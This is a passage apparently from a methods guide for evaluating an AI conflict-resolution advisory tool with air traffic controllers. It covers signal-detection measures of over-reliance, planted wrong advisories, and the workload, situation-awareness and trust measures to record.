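A d′ of zero would mean that controllers accept wrong advisories as often as correct ones. A negative c means that they lean towards accepting advisories. The explanations made the controllers much more willing to accept advisories and, if anything, slightly worse at telling good ones from bad.

Whether the explanations do more harm than good depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious the resulting mistakes are. In 1,000 advisories of which 50 are wrong, the explanations lead controllers to accept about 48 more correct advisories and 10 more wrong ones. A needless rejection usually adds a few seconds of work, whereas a wrong turn can cause two aircraft to lose separation, so most providers would probably decide against the explanations. Judged only by the number of right responses, controllers would still do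 better with the explanations as long as fewer than one advisory in five was wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared a plain overall recommendation with a richer interface that added explanations and separate advice for each type of input data. The AI was correct in 75 per cent of trials. With the richer interface, participants accepted correct advice more often (77.4 per cent against 67.8) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4 per cent against 43.8). The share of right responses, which the researchers call appropriate reliance, rose from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent. Yet d′ calculated from these rates was low with both interfaces, at about 0.31 for the plain one and 0.38 for the richer one, and the researchers conclude that people did not get better at telling correct advice from incorrect. If half the advice had been wrong, the same behaviour would have scored 55.8 per cent with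 the plain interface and 56.4 with the richer one. A single percentage for appropriate reliance is therefore hard to interpret without the separate rates for correct and wrong advice.

Agreement with the AI also doesn't always show reliance, because the operator may have been about to do the same thing anyway. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by looking at cases where the person's own judgement differed from the AI's, using ten datasets that covered medical diagnosis, misinformation and other judgements. In those cases, people adopted correct advice only 34 per cent of the time and rejected wrong advice 80 per cent of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a criterion well on the side of rejection. Accepting too readily, as the invented controllers do, is therefore not the general rule. Researchers running an air traffic trial could ask for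 the controller's own solution before revealing the advisory, but this takes time and makes controllers think harder about the conflict than they might at work.

Precision is a worse problem. In the invented trial, each controller meets six conflicts with each AI display. If one of the six advisories is wrong, the trial collects 18 responses to wrong advice per display. The difference between the two d′ values then has a standard error of about 0.5, so the trial could not detect a fall of 0.14. If the responses are treated as independent, detecting even the large rise in wrong acceptances, from 40 to 60 per cent, with 80 per cent power would take about 94 wrong advisories per display, or more than five of every six.

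### An AI that fails in predictable conditions

Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, made their AI fail in particular weather conditions, a weakness that people could in principle discover. The AI was right in 60 per cent of cases. The 180 online participants, who needed no relevant experience, played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to execute or abort a probe's landing. They studied six charts of the proposed trajectory, made a first decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision.

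The experiment crossed four transparency techniques with two levels of what the researchers call trajectory awareness. Participants saw either no additional information, screens describing the conditions for landing (including the weather), a one-sentence explanation of the AI's verdict, or both the screens and the explanation. In half of the eight combinations, participants only looked at the trajectory charts, while in the rest they also marked each chart as good, bad or doubtful. Each participant worked under one combination, completing six practice rounds and then ten scored tasks without feedback.

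About 70 per cent of final decisions were correct without transparency, compared with about 80 per cent with any of the three techniques, which did not differ significantly from one another. When the AI was wrong, agreement with it fell towards 40 per cent in the groups with transparency, so a good deal of over-reliance remained. People who saw only the explanation changed their decisions to match the AI somewhat more often than those who saw the landing conditions. Trust ratings stayed close to 1 on a scale from −3 to 3 in every group, so a trial that collected only those ratings would have missed the difference in performance.

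Two features of the design weaken the comparison. Participants were not randomly assigned to the four transparency groups, because the data for the groups with no transparency and with landing conditions alone came from the researchers' earlier experiments. People who saw the landing conditions were better at working out when the AI failed, but this result is partly built into the design, since the failures depended on the weather and the other groups had no weather screen. The paper's text also reports that only transparency had a significant effect on correct decisions, but its table gives p = 0.014 for trajectory awareness.

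Making the AI fail predictably is a good idea in a trial, because researchers can ask the operators afterwards when it tends to go wrong and see who has understood the pattern. If the errors are random, operators can only become more or less suspicious of the AI in general. All the operators must have access to the clue that predicts the errors.

### Doctors who receive unsafe advice

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues at Imperial College London had 38 doctors treat simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw the doses an AI recommended, and then confirmed or changed their own. They also said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses automatically.

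The researchers wrote all the recommendations instead of using a real AI. They wrote safe and unsafe versions for the patients, and defined unsafe as extreme under- or overdosing. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The first recommendation was always safe, to let some trust develop.

Doctors stopped 83 per cent of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the 152 safe ones. If every recommendation they did not stop counts as accepted, d′ is about 1.5. The paper's abstract reports 92 per cent for unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent for safe ones, but these figures are not comparable because only the 92 per cent includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion. Doctors asked for one after 36 per cent of safe recommendations, so the comparable figure for safe recommendations must be at least 36 per cent.

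The researcher playing the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation. Two junior doctors gave in and let an unsafe dose go ahead. Two out of 38 is too few to estimate how common this is. But colleagues comment on advice in real wards and control rooms, and few trials include them.

The researchers also tracked the doctors' gaze, with usable recordings from 19 of the 38. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) on the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations received 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. This difference was not significant, but the sample was too small to settle the question. The doctors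 also did not look at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more often when the advice was unsafe. They seem to have recognised the unsafe doses without investigating why the AI had proposed them.

Each patient's explanations were identical for the safe and unsafe advice, so reading them could have done little to expose the mistake. The result is therefore weak evidence that explanations do not help people catch errors. In Srivastava and Feigh's experiment, by contrast, the explanation of a wrong verdict cited charts that contradicted the verdict or were ambiguous. Anyone who plans a wrong advisory also has to choose its explanation, and that choice can decide the result. The soundest choice is the explanation the real system would display in that situation.

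The researchers acknowledge that the extreme doses probably made the doctors look good. Subtler errors are harder to catch. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

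### Errors the AI makes by itself

A trial can also use a working AI and rely on the mistakes it happens to make. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) did this with 13 family doctors and 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The cases were hard enough that the AI's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations. The doctors could see the wrong suggestion in 51 of these, and their first diagnosis matched it in 29 (57 per cent).

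Over-reliance may not explain all of that, because difficult cases mislead doctors and AI in the same way. The researchers had also left the AI running, hidden from view, in the consultations without assistance, and there the doctors' first diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one in 19 of 47 cases (40 per cent). After adjustment, seeing the suggestion raised the rate of such matches by 17 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3 points lower to 37 points higher. The result is therefore compatible with no effect and with a very large one. The doctors rated their satisfaction with the system at 4.5 out of 5.

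Air traffic trials could copy the practice of running the AI unseen in the baseline, which takes almost no extra effort. A controller using today's tools may choose the same poor turn the AI would have proposed.

Other studies report much lower rates, partly because they use a different denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent. The 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong, so this figure is not comparable with the 57 per cent above. Time pressure did not make the reversals more frequent but did seem to make the resulting errors larger, which is a reason to insert wrong advisories in heavy traffic as well as light.

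### Only one first surprise

In real use, the failure that matters most may be the first one after months of good advice. A trial can test each operator's response to that kind of surprise only once, because an operator who has caught the AI in a bad mistake judges its next advisory differently.

Dissanayake and colleagues offer some evidence of how alertness changes. Participants fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first round of tasks. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 51 per cent in the second round, although practice may account for part of the gain. The alertness may not last. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*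 (2026), performance dropped sharply when the AI's quality got worse partway through, and partly recovered as people adapted. An average over all the failures in a session mixes these phases, and usually makes the operators' response to the first failure look better than it was.

The provider can handle this by keeping its six main runs free of planned failures and adding a seventh in which the last advisory is wrong. Nine controllers work the seventh run with explanations and nine without, and each of the 18 meets a planned failure for the first time. If 7 of them accept the turn, the true rate could lie between about 20 and 61 per cent, and groups of nine are again too small to compare the displays. The seventh run will still provide the trial's best evidence of what happens when nobody expects an error.

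After that, wrong advisories no longer surprise the controllers, so the provider can plant errors freely. Each controller could work 24 short runs of one conflict each, 12 with each AI display, with half of the advisories wrong. At two and a half minutes per run, this takes each controller an hour. Across all controllers it gives 108 wrong advisories per display, enough to detect the rise from 40 to 60 per cent. These runs show only how well alert controllers can tell good advice from bad, not how they would behave on an ordinary shift.

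The briefing controllers receive beforehand also matters. The Imperial College team told its doctors that the AI had done well on past data but that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 clinicians learned that the system could occasionally make mistakes, but not how often. Both briefings are honest without revealing the failure in advance. Controllers from the same centre will talk to each other, so the trial team should ask them not to discuss the last run until everyone has finished.

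### Errors that are too frequent

The AI's advice was wrong in a quarter of the cases in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, a third in the intensive-care simulation and two-fifths in Srivastava and Feigh's experiment. No provider would put a system that was wrong this often into service. Researchers use these high rates because they need enough errors to analyse, but participants also learn to expect errors.

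The clearest measurement of this effect comes from a study of breast cancer screening that did not involve AI. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1 per cent of the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, and the radiologists knew they were in a study. But the researchers point out that, if anything, motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

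Research on automation supports this. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the system was less reliable. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail only once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of any error.

A trial in which the AI is often wrong is therefore likely to overstate how many wrong advisories controllers would catch in service, and to understate how many correct ones they would accept. In the invented figures, the controllers with d′ = 1.53 accepted 90 per cent of correct advisories and 40 per cent of wrong ones. If months of good advice moved their criterion from −0.51 to −1 but left their discrimination unchanged, they would accept 96 per cent of correct advisories and 59 per cent of wrong ones. Their discrimination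 may well decline too if they stop looking closely, and they would then accept even more of the wrong advisories.

A day in the simulator is too short to reproduce the AI's real error rate. If one advisory in 1,000 is wrong in service, the 216 advisories in the six main runs would include an error in only about one of every five such trials. People also tend to miss rare targets, and training does not easily fix this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency as stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tried in one set of experiments, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. A simulator session with many planned failures is much like one of these bursts.

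The method used in the mammography study could be adapted for air traffic controllers. Nobody can plant a wrong advisory in live traffic, but controllers return to the simulator for refresher training, and a provider could hide one in an occasional session among many sound advisories. Results would take months to accumulate because most sessions would contribute none, but the controllers would meet the error in a state of mind closer to the one they bring to work.

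## Choosing objective and subjective measures

After settling the runs and the planned errors, the provider has to decide what to record. An objective measure is a quantity recorded without asking anyone's opinion, such as response time, while a subjective measure is a person's own report or judgement. People often confuse this distinction with the one between quantitative material, meaning numbers, and qualitative material, such as words and recordings.

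A trust rating from 1 to 5 is subjective and quantitative. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), players of a game rated how much they would trust each of two AIs in future, then explained both ratings in their own words. The explanations are subjective and qualitative. Putting an opinion on a scale makes it easier to average but no more objective, so an instructor's score for a controller's work is also subjective. A screen recording is objective and qualitative, and someone has to count or time something in it to obtain a measure.

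### Safety and efficiency

The simulator logs the position of every aircraft throughout the run, so the analyst can find each loss of separation, when two aircraft are closer than both the horizontal and vertical limits. With 18 controllers there will be few such losses, perhaps none. The trial therefore also needs a measure of margin that varies from run to run, such as the distance between two aircraft at their closest point of approach.

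Miles and feet need a common scale for this. Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control*, describe a conflict tool from the European project AWARE that counts 1,000 feet as 5 miles and adds the two distances:

severity = horizontal separation + vertical separation × (5 miles / 1,000 feet)

Two aircraft 2.5 miles apart at the same altitude score 2.5, and so does a pair with one aircraft 500 feet directly above the other, because each pair has half the separation it needs. Measured by plain distance, the second pair would look about 30 times worse, since 500 feet is only 0.08 miles.

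The AWARE tool uses this sum to locate the closest point, but the sum would make a poor safety score for a trial. A pair 4 miles and 900 feet apart has lost separation and scores 8.5, while a pair 6 miles apart at the same altitude is legal and scores 6. The invented trial can instead divide each distance by its required minimum and take the larger result. Any value below 1 is then a loss of separation. The first pair scores 0.9 and the second scores 1.2.

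A wider margin isn't always better, because a controller who keeps every pair of aircraft 15 miles apart makes them fly further than necessary. The provider therefore also logs extra distance flown, delay on leaving the sector and the number of instructions. A low number of instructions can mean that the controller planned well or has fallen behind. To detect controllers who had fallen behind, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, counted the control actions still to be done when the scenario ended.

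False alerts are hard to count because once a controller has turned an aircraft, nobody can observe whether the predicted conflict would have happened. To find out, the team can save the state of the simulator at each alert and later run it forward without the controller's instructions. The team also has to separate conflict alerts from milder notices. The AWARE tool flags pairs of aircraft that will pass within 10 miles and 1,000 feet of each other even if they will stay legally separated, so an analyst who treated those notices as conflict alerts would count many of them as false.

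### Responses to advice

For each advisory, the log should show whether the controller accepted, changed or rejected it, and when. The trial team needs to set the rules for classifying these responses before the first run. For example, if the AI proposes turning an aircraft 15 degrees right, turning it 20 degrees right counts as a change, and turning the other aircraft instead counts as a rejection.

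A controller may read the advisory, ignore the accept button and give exactly the proposed turn by radio. Software that counts button presses would record this as a rejection, so the analyst should compare the advisory with the instruction the aircraft received, however the controller sent it.

Advisories also go out of date. The AWARE tool checks that a manoeuvre works if the aircraft starts it at once, after 15 seconds or after 30 seconds, and then recalculates. A controller who responds after 35 seconds may be answering a different advisory from the one they began to read, so the log must record which version was on the screen.

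Response time is easy to record but hard to interpret. Controllers may respond sooner because they understood the conflict sooner, or because they stopped checking the advisories. The planned errors help distinguish the two, since a controller who has stopped checking will also accept wrong advisories quickly. A slow response can be deliberate, because controllers sometimes wait to see whether a climbing aircraft will clear the level in time. A display that prompts them to act earlier may only cause unnecessary turns.

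Some conflicts will have no response time because an earlier instruction has already removed them. Leaving them out makes the average depend on which conflicts remain, and these may differ between displays. The provider should report the number of removed conflicts for each display next to the average.

### Workload

The most common instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire developed for aviation. A systematic review, *Examining Mental Workload Relating to Digital Health Technologies in Health Care*, found it or an adapted version in 13 of 25 studies. After a run, the controller rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. The raw score is the average of the six ratings.

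For the weighted score, the controller also goes through the 15 possible pairs of dimensions and picks the more important one in each. A flight simulation study, *Effects of MRI-Navigated Intermittent Theta Burst Stimulation on Task Performance*, gives the formula, where *r* is a rating and *w* is the number of times the person picked that dimension:

weighted score = (r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + … + r₆w₆) / 15

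Suppose a controller completing the NASA-TLX rates mental demand at 80, time pressure at 70, effort at 60, frustration at 40, performance at 30 and physical demand at 10, and picks them 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times in the pairwise comparisons. The weighted score is 65 and the raw score is 48. That gap is more than three times the provider's 5-point limit on added workload, so comparing a weighted score with a raw one could hide a breach of the limit or show one that didn't happen.

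The raw, unweighted version is probably the better choice. The health review reports that weighting makes little difference to how well the scales detect changes. In the flight study, participants gave all 21 answers in about 30 seconds, or less than 1.5 seconds per answer. People can hardly think through 15 comparisons at that speed. The study also collected new weights after every phase, so a participant's score could change even if all six ratings stayed the same.

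The six ratings show where the workload comes from, according to *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*. The average can hide this. If the AI raised frustration by 30 points and left the other five ratings unchanged, the average would rise by only 5 points and the tool would still pass. The provider should publish the six ratings as well as the average.

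#### Ratings during the run

Instantaneous self-assessment (ISA) can show when the work was hardest, whereas NASA-TLX gives only one score for 25 minutes. *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)* describes a keyboard with five keys at each working position. When a light comes on, the controller presses a key from 1 (nothing to do) to 5 (overloaded and losing the full picture). Pang and colleagues used a similar scale from 1 to 7.

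Averages can be misleading here too. A controller could keep up the pace at level 3 continuously, but nobody could work at level 4 for very long. A controller who spends half the run at 2 and half at 4 averages 3 without ever working at that level. The share of ratings at 4 or 5 is more useful than the average.

A conflict can make a controller busy for only a few seconds. Verwey and Veltman, in *Detecting Short Periods of Elevated Workload*, compared nine techniques for measuring workload in 12 people who drove a car while doing extra tasks for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Ratings and performance on a secondary task could both detect the 10-second periods.

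A secondary task is an extra task that people do with whatever attention the main task leaves them. A task from the real job, such as accepting aircraft that the neighbouring sector offers, is better than pressing a button at a tone, because controllers can see that the tone doesn't matter. If acceptance takes 4 seconds in quiet traffic and 12 in heavy traffic, the controller has less attention to spare in heavy traffic. The measure works only if controllers give the task the same priority with every display.

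#### Signals from the brain and body

Heart rate, skin conductance, eye movements and brain activity provide continuous data without asking the controller anything. ARTIMATION, a European project on explainable AI for air traffic, planned to use such signals to assess workload, stress and acceptance, according to CORDIS's *Building trust in air traffic management AI*. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, describe how this worked for 11 experienced controllers and 10 students, who wore a headset with eight electrodes to record electroencephalography (EEG), the electrical activity of the brain. The workload index was

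workload = theta activity at the front of the head / alpha activity towards the back

Theta and alpha are EEG frequency bands. With more mental effort, theta tends to rise at the front of the head and alpha to fall towards the back, so the ratio of theta to alpha goes up. The bands differ between people, so each participant sat with closed eyes for a minute while the researchers found their alpha peak. For someone with a peak at 10 hertz, theta runs from 4 to 8 hertz and alpha from 8 to 12.

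Cartocci and colleagues also computed an "acceptance" index by subtracting alpha activity at the left front of the head from alpha activity at the right front. Alpha falls where the brain is more active, so a high value means the left side is more active, which some psychologists link to approaching things instead of withdrawing from them. A controller could feel drawn to an attractive display and still reject most of its advice, so a trial report should not use "acceptance" for both this index and how often controllers accept advisories.

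Pang and colleagues warn that intrusive sensors add stress and discomfort, and that camera-based alternatives raise privacy concerns. The equipment is getting lighter, as in *Rapid Mental Workload Detection of Air Traffic Controllers with Three EEG Sensors*, which tested 41 licensed controllers. That sample is valuable because most participants in the earlier experiments the paper discusses were students. Researchers now also want to use these signals in live work. *DMG-GCN* describes the aim as adjusting the automation's help from moment to moment as the controller's mental state changes.

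In the invented trial, EEG would be an optional extra. The result would be hard to use because nobody has set a level of the EEG index at which a tool should fail. It also might not agree with the questionnaire. Matthews and colleagues (2019) suggest treating workload ratings as people's perceptions of themselves, which are only loosely related to their brain activity. In ARTIMATION, the explanations lowered the EEG index, but experienced controllers complained that the explanations could clutter the screen.

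### Situation awareness

Most measures of situation awareness follow human factors researcher Mica Endsley's three-level model of perception, understanding and projection. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, by Moens, Lydon and colleagues, combined 14 systematic reviews and found 38 measurement tools. Three of them come up repeatedly in air traffic control.

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze the simulation at a random moment, blank the screens and ask participants questions. In the version that *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* describes, the controller marks every aircraft on a map of the sector, and the analyst compares the map with the simulator's data. The data don't yet contain answers to questions about the future, so an experienced observer has to supply them. The score is objective, but its quality depends on how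 well an expert chose the questions.

SAGAT has the best supporting evidence. It detected a difference that the researchers had expected in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that followed the intended procedure. Its main rival, SPAM, did so in 64 per cent of studies. However, as Moens and colleagues point out, the evidence for SAGAT comes from reviews by Endsley, who developed it. The reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers, which is reassuring, but published studies may have used better questions than an ordinary trial would.

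The procedure is demanding. Moens and colleagues recommend at least two or three freezes per scenario, three to six minutes apart, with none in the first three minutes. They recommend asking 10 to 15 questions per freeze and keeping each freeze to two minutes or less. Participants also need three to five training trials, and the analyst should not add up scores across levels.

The invented trial's main runs have no room for freezes. Timing three conflicts from six minutes before the closest point takes up 18 of the 25 minutes, and a freeze during any of those would spoil the response times. Controllers could easily predict freezes confined to the other 7 minutes. The provider therefore needs separate runs, say one per display, each with 15 minutes of simulation and three two-minute freezes. These would add 63 minutes per controller. With practice, the main runs, the surprise run and the short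 runs with planned errors, the day would include nearly six and a half hours in the simulator, before any breaks or interviews. Testing the awareness criterion properly may therefore require a second day.

The questions also need adapting to the AI. If the display has just marked two aircraft as a conflict, a controller who names those two may only be repeating the AI's output. Questions about traffic outside the advisory, such as which aircraft will reach the sector boundary next, can show whether the AI has narrowed the controller's attention.

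#### Asking while the simulation runs

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the traffic keeps moving and the screen stays visible. A researcher calls the controller, who picks up when ready and answers a question such as whether two named aircraft will be in conflict. The time taken to pick up reflects workload, and the time then taken to answer reflects awareness. Because the controller can look for the answer on the screen, speed is a better measure of awareness than accuracy. In *Comparing Situation Awareness Measurement Techniques in a Low Fidelity Air Traffic Control Simulation*, Pierce, Strybel and Vu (2008) found that response times predicted task performance better than correct answers did.

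Letting controllers delay taking a question is also a weakness, because a busy controller waits for a quiet moment. The answers therefore come disproportionately from moments when awareness was least at risk.

#### Self-ratings of awareness

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate the demand on their attention, the attention they had available and their understanding of the situation. The score is

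SART = understanding − (demand − available attention)

On 7-point scales, a controller who rates understanding at 5, demand at 3 and available attention at 5 gets an awareness score of 7. If heavier traffic raises demand to 6 and the other two ratings stay the same, the score falls to 4, even though the controller understands the situation just as well. The formula therefore makes workload part of the awareness score. Moens and colleagues conclude that self-ratings mostly measure confidence in one's awareness. That confidence is still worth measuring, because a controller who is confident but wrong has no reason to check the situation again.

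EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, developed two instruments for measuring controllers' situation awareness. With SASHA_L, controllers answer questions during a simulation. SASHA_Q is a questionnaire about elements of awareness that controllers identified as important. A provider that has used these instruments in earlier simulations may prefer to keep using them, since its awareness criterion depends on comparison with earlier tools.

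None of these scores can replace a measure of performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and performance. Durso and colleagues tested air traffic control instructors with SAGAT, SPAM and SART. Instructors who knew more about the present situation had more actions left to do at the end, while those with a better grasp of the future had fewer. Durso and colleagues suggest that a controller can concentrate on the present at the expense of the future. A display that improves only the answers about the present may therefore do little to improve performance.

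### Trust and understanding

Many trials measure trust with questionnaires. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), participants answered two parts of the Trust in Automation (TiA) questionnaire after using explanations, one about how predictable and comprehensible the system was and one about trust. They answered the parts on familiarity with similar systems and general propensity to trust after the whole session. For the invented trial, it would be better to ask about propensity to trust before the first run, because a good or bad hour with the AI may affect the answer.

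Researchers also often write their own scales, which need checking. Cartocci and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to use the tool in future and whether they liked its interface, then combined the two answers into one index because they correlated at 0.76. Combining them reduces noise, but polite participants would produce the same correlation by agreeing with everything. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes a 5-point helpfulness scale that labels both 2 and 4 "somewhat helpful", so an analyst could not be sure what a 2 meant. A pilot study should catch this kind of error.

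A single trust score may be the wrong measure to collect from controllers. Procter and Rouncefield, in *Trustworthy AI* (2025), found that British controllers work safely with tools that are not fully dependable, because they know where they can and can't rely on each tool. A controller who trusts the AI with crossing traffic but not with climbing aircraft may rate it 3 out of 5, and so may a colleague who doesn't know when it is dependable. Asking about each type of conflict separately would distinguish the two, and the analyst could compare the answers with the AI's accuracy for each type.

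Trials that collect ratings also need to observe reliance, because ratings can stay the same while decisions change, as in Srivastava and Feigh's experiment. Reliance is ambiguous too, because a controller with three other problems to solve may accept an advisory without trusting it.

People can rate a tool more highly because it is new. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), participants supervised a collision-avoidance system for ships that explained its proposed manoeuvre by comparing it with an alternative. They liked the explanations, but the researchers warn that novelty may have raised the ratings. A single-day trial cannot rule this out, so it would help to repeat the questions when the controllers return for refresher training.

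Researchers also often measure understanding only by asking participants about it. *CoAX* (2026) tested it by having participants predict the AI's output, with and without an explanation. Similarly, before each advisory appears, controllers could predict which aircraft the AI will propose to turn. A controller who rates the explanations as perfectly clear but predicts no better with them has probably learned little about how the AI works.

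### Watching and asking

The numbers may show that controllers rejected a third of the advisories in heavy traffic, but they seldom show why, so the provider also needs to observe the controllers and talk to them.

An observer behind the controller can note what the log doesn't record, for example that the controller leaned forward, opened an explanation, closed it after two seconds and measured the distance by hand. Observers should write facts and interpretations in separate columns. Another observer can confirm "measured the distance by hand", but "didn't believe the AI" is a guess to raise in the interview. Observers can also give ratings, as the instructors in Carvell and colleagues' assessments did. But situation awareness is hard to see from outside, and Moens and colleagues found that observers of health workers often agreed less about it than about skills like communication.

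Thinking aloud gives more direct access to a person's reasoning. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to comment while they watched two AI agents control a simulated sector. The agents were Hawk, which follows rules, and Falcon, which optimises the plans of several aircraft together. The display marked the aircraft each agent treated as relevant to its decision and, for Falcon, the planned routes.

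At one point Hawk treated the chance that a fast aircraft would catch up with a slower one as a risk. The controllers pointed out that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which closes the gap by one mile every five minutes. One controller remarked that the slower aircraft "was never really relevant traffic". This comment identifies a fault that a developer can fix, whereas a questionnaire might have produced only a low rating for Hawk.

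These controllers could talk freely because they were only watching. Controllers in the invented trial are already talking to pilots, and a running commentary would interfere with their radio calls. The wording of prompts also matters. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* lists questions for participants who fall silent, including several about why they did something. People can nearly always give a reason, whether or not it influenced them, so "What are you looking at now?" is a safer prompt during the task.

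#### Debriefing with a replay

Alternatively, controllers can work in silence and go through a recording with the team afterwards. Each controller has 18 conflicts in the main runs, which is too many to discuss. The team might choose six from the log: two rejected advisories, two unusually slow responses and two ordinary acceptances. Including ordinary acceptances keeps the discussion from covering only problems and helps the provider learn whether controllers read the advice they accepted.

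The interviewer stops the replay just before the controller acted and asks what the controller saw and expected to happen. The interviewer asks about the AI's explanation later, because mentioning it first suggests that it should have mattered. Showing the outcome too early can also bias the answers, because people who know that a turn worked tend to remember having been sure of it.

Cartocci and colleagues held a short interview after each scenario and a longer one at the end. Interviewing after each scenario captures fresher impressions, but a controller who has just explained why they doubted the AI may watch it more closely in the next run. The invented trial therefore leaves its replay until after the surprise run and uses the recording to refresh the controllers' memories.

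#### Turning notes into themes

An analyst then divides the transcripts into short passages, labels each with one or more codes, and groups related codes into themes. The codes can come from the material itself. *CoAX* used this approach, known as grounded theory, to work out how people reasoned with explanations. The team can also start with questions. Procter and colleagues organised their analysis around whether the agents picked out the right aircraft, whether controllers could make sense of the plans, and how transparency related to trust.

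The remark about the 12 knots shows why a simple count of positive and negative comments can mislead. The remark is critical of Hawk but favourable to the display, which made the mistake visible. It needs at least two codes, one for the agent's error and one for the controller's success in spotting it.

A second person should code part of the material without seeing the first person's codes. Percentage agreement flatters them when a code is rare, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

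κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each apply the code "distrust" to 20 of 200 passages and agree on 180, their agreement is 90 per cent. Chance alone would give 82 per cent, so kappa is only 0.44. Both applied the code to just 10 of the 30 passages that either marked. They should discuss the definition and code the passages again.

When the team reports the themes, it should give the number of controllers who raised each one as well as the number of comments, because 15 complaints about clutter could come from 15 controllers or from just one.

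### When measuring disturbs the work

Several of these methods change the performance they are supposed to record. Tattersall and Foord tested ISA in *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload* (1996). The ratings agreed reasonably well with later ratings, heart rate variability and task performance. But people did worse at their main task, tracking, whenever they had to give a rating, whether aloud or by key press.

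SPAM can have the same effect. In *Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026), 50 psychology students learned to control simulated traffic, and most of them received a call with three questions every two minutes. In the first scenario, the group without calls had the fewest conflicts and the group with questions about the future had the most. In *The Effect of Situation Presence Assessment Method (SPAM) on Air Traffic Control*, Zhang (2016) found that air traffic control students performed worse just after the questions than just before, even though a "Ready" signal preceded each question. Both studies tested students, and experienced controllers may cope better.

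Freezing the simulation to ask questions, as SAGAT does, seems to do less harm than asking them while it runs, as SPAM does. According to Moens and colleagues, Endsley's review found harm to performance or workload in 6 of 15 SPAM studies and none of 11 SAGAT studies. It is less clear whether a freeze changes awareness itself. A question about an aircraft may remind the controller to look at it when the traffic restarts. Interruptions can also reduce awareness. *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found this effect in a study of 44 new graduates.

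Interruptions probably delay controllers more when they are busy, so a measure that interrupts them could make a comparison between displays unfair. Suppose that ISA prompts delay responses by 3 seconds with today's tools and by 1 second with the AI. The AI would then appear to save 2 seconds more than it does in uninterrupted work, a large error when the provider is looking for a saving of 5 seconds. The invented trial therefore leaves ISA and SPAM out of its six main runs. It collects data from the log and the handover task during each run, and controllers fill in NASA-TLX afterwards.

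### Measures for a conflict-resolution tool

The table lists at least one objective and one subjective measure for each question about the invented tool. The response time in the third row is the main measure, so collecting it takes priority over any other method that needs the same minutes.

| Question | Objective measure | Subjective measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do aircraft stay safely apart? | Losses of separation, and each pair's smallest margin relative to the minima | Controller's account, during the replay, of any moment that felt unsafe |
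| Does traffic flow efficiently? | Extra distance flown, delay on leaving the sector, instructions given and actions left at the end | Controller's view of whether the solutions were tidy |
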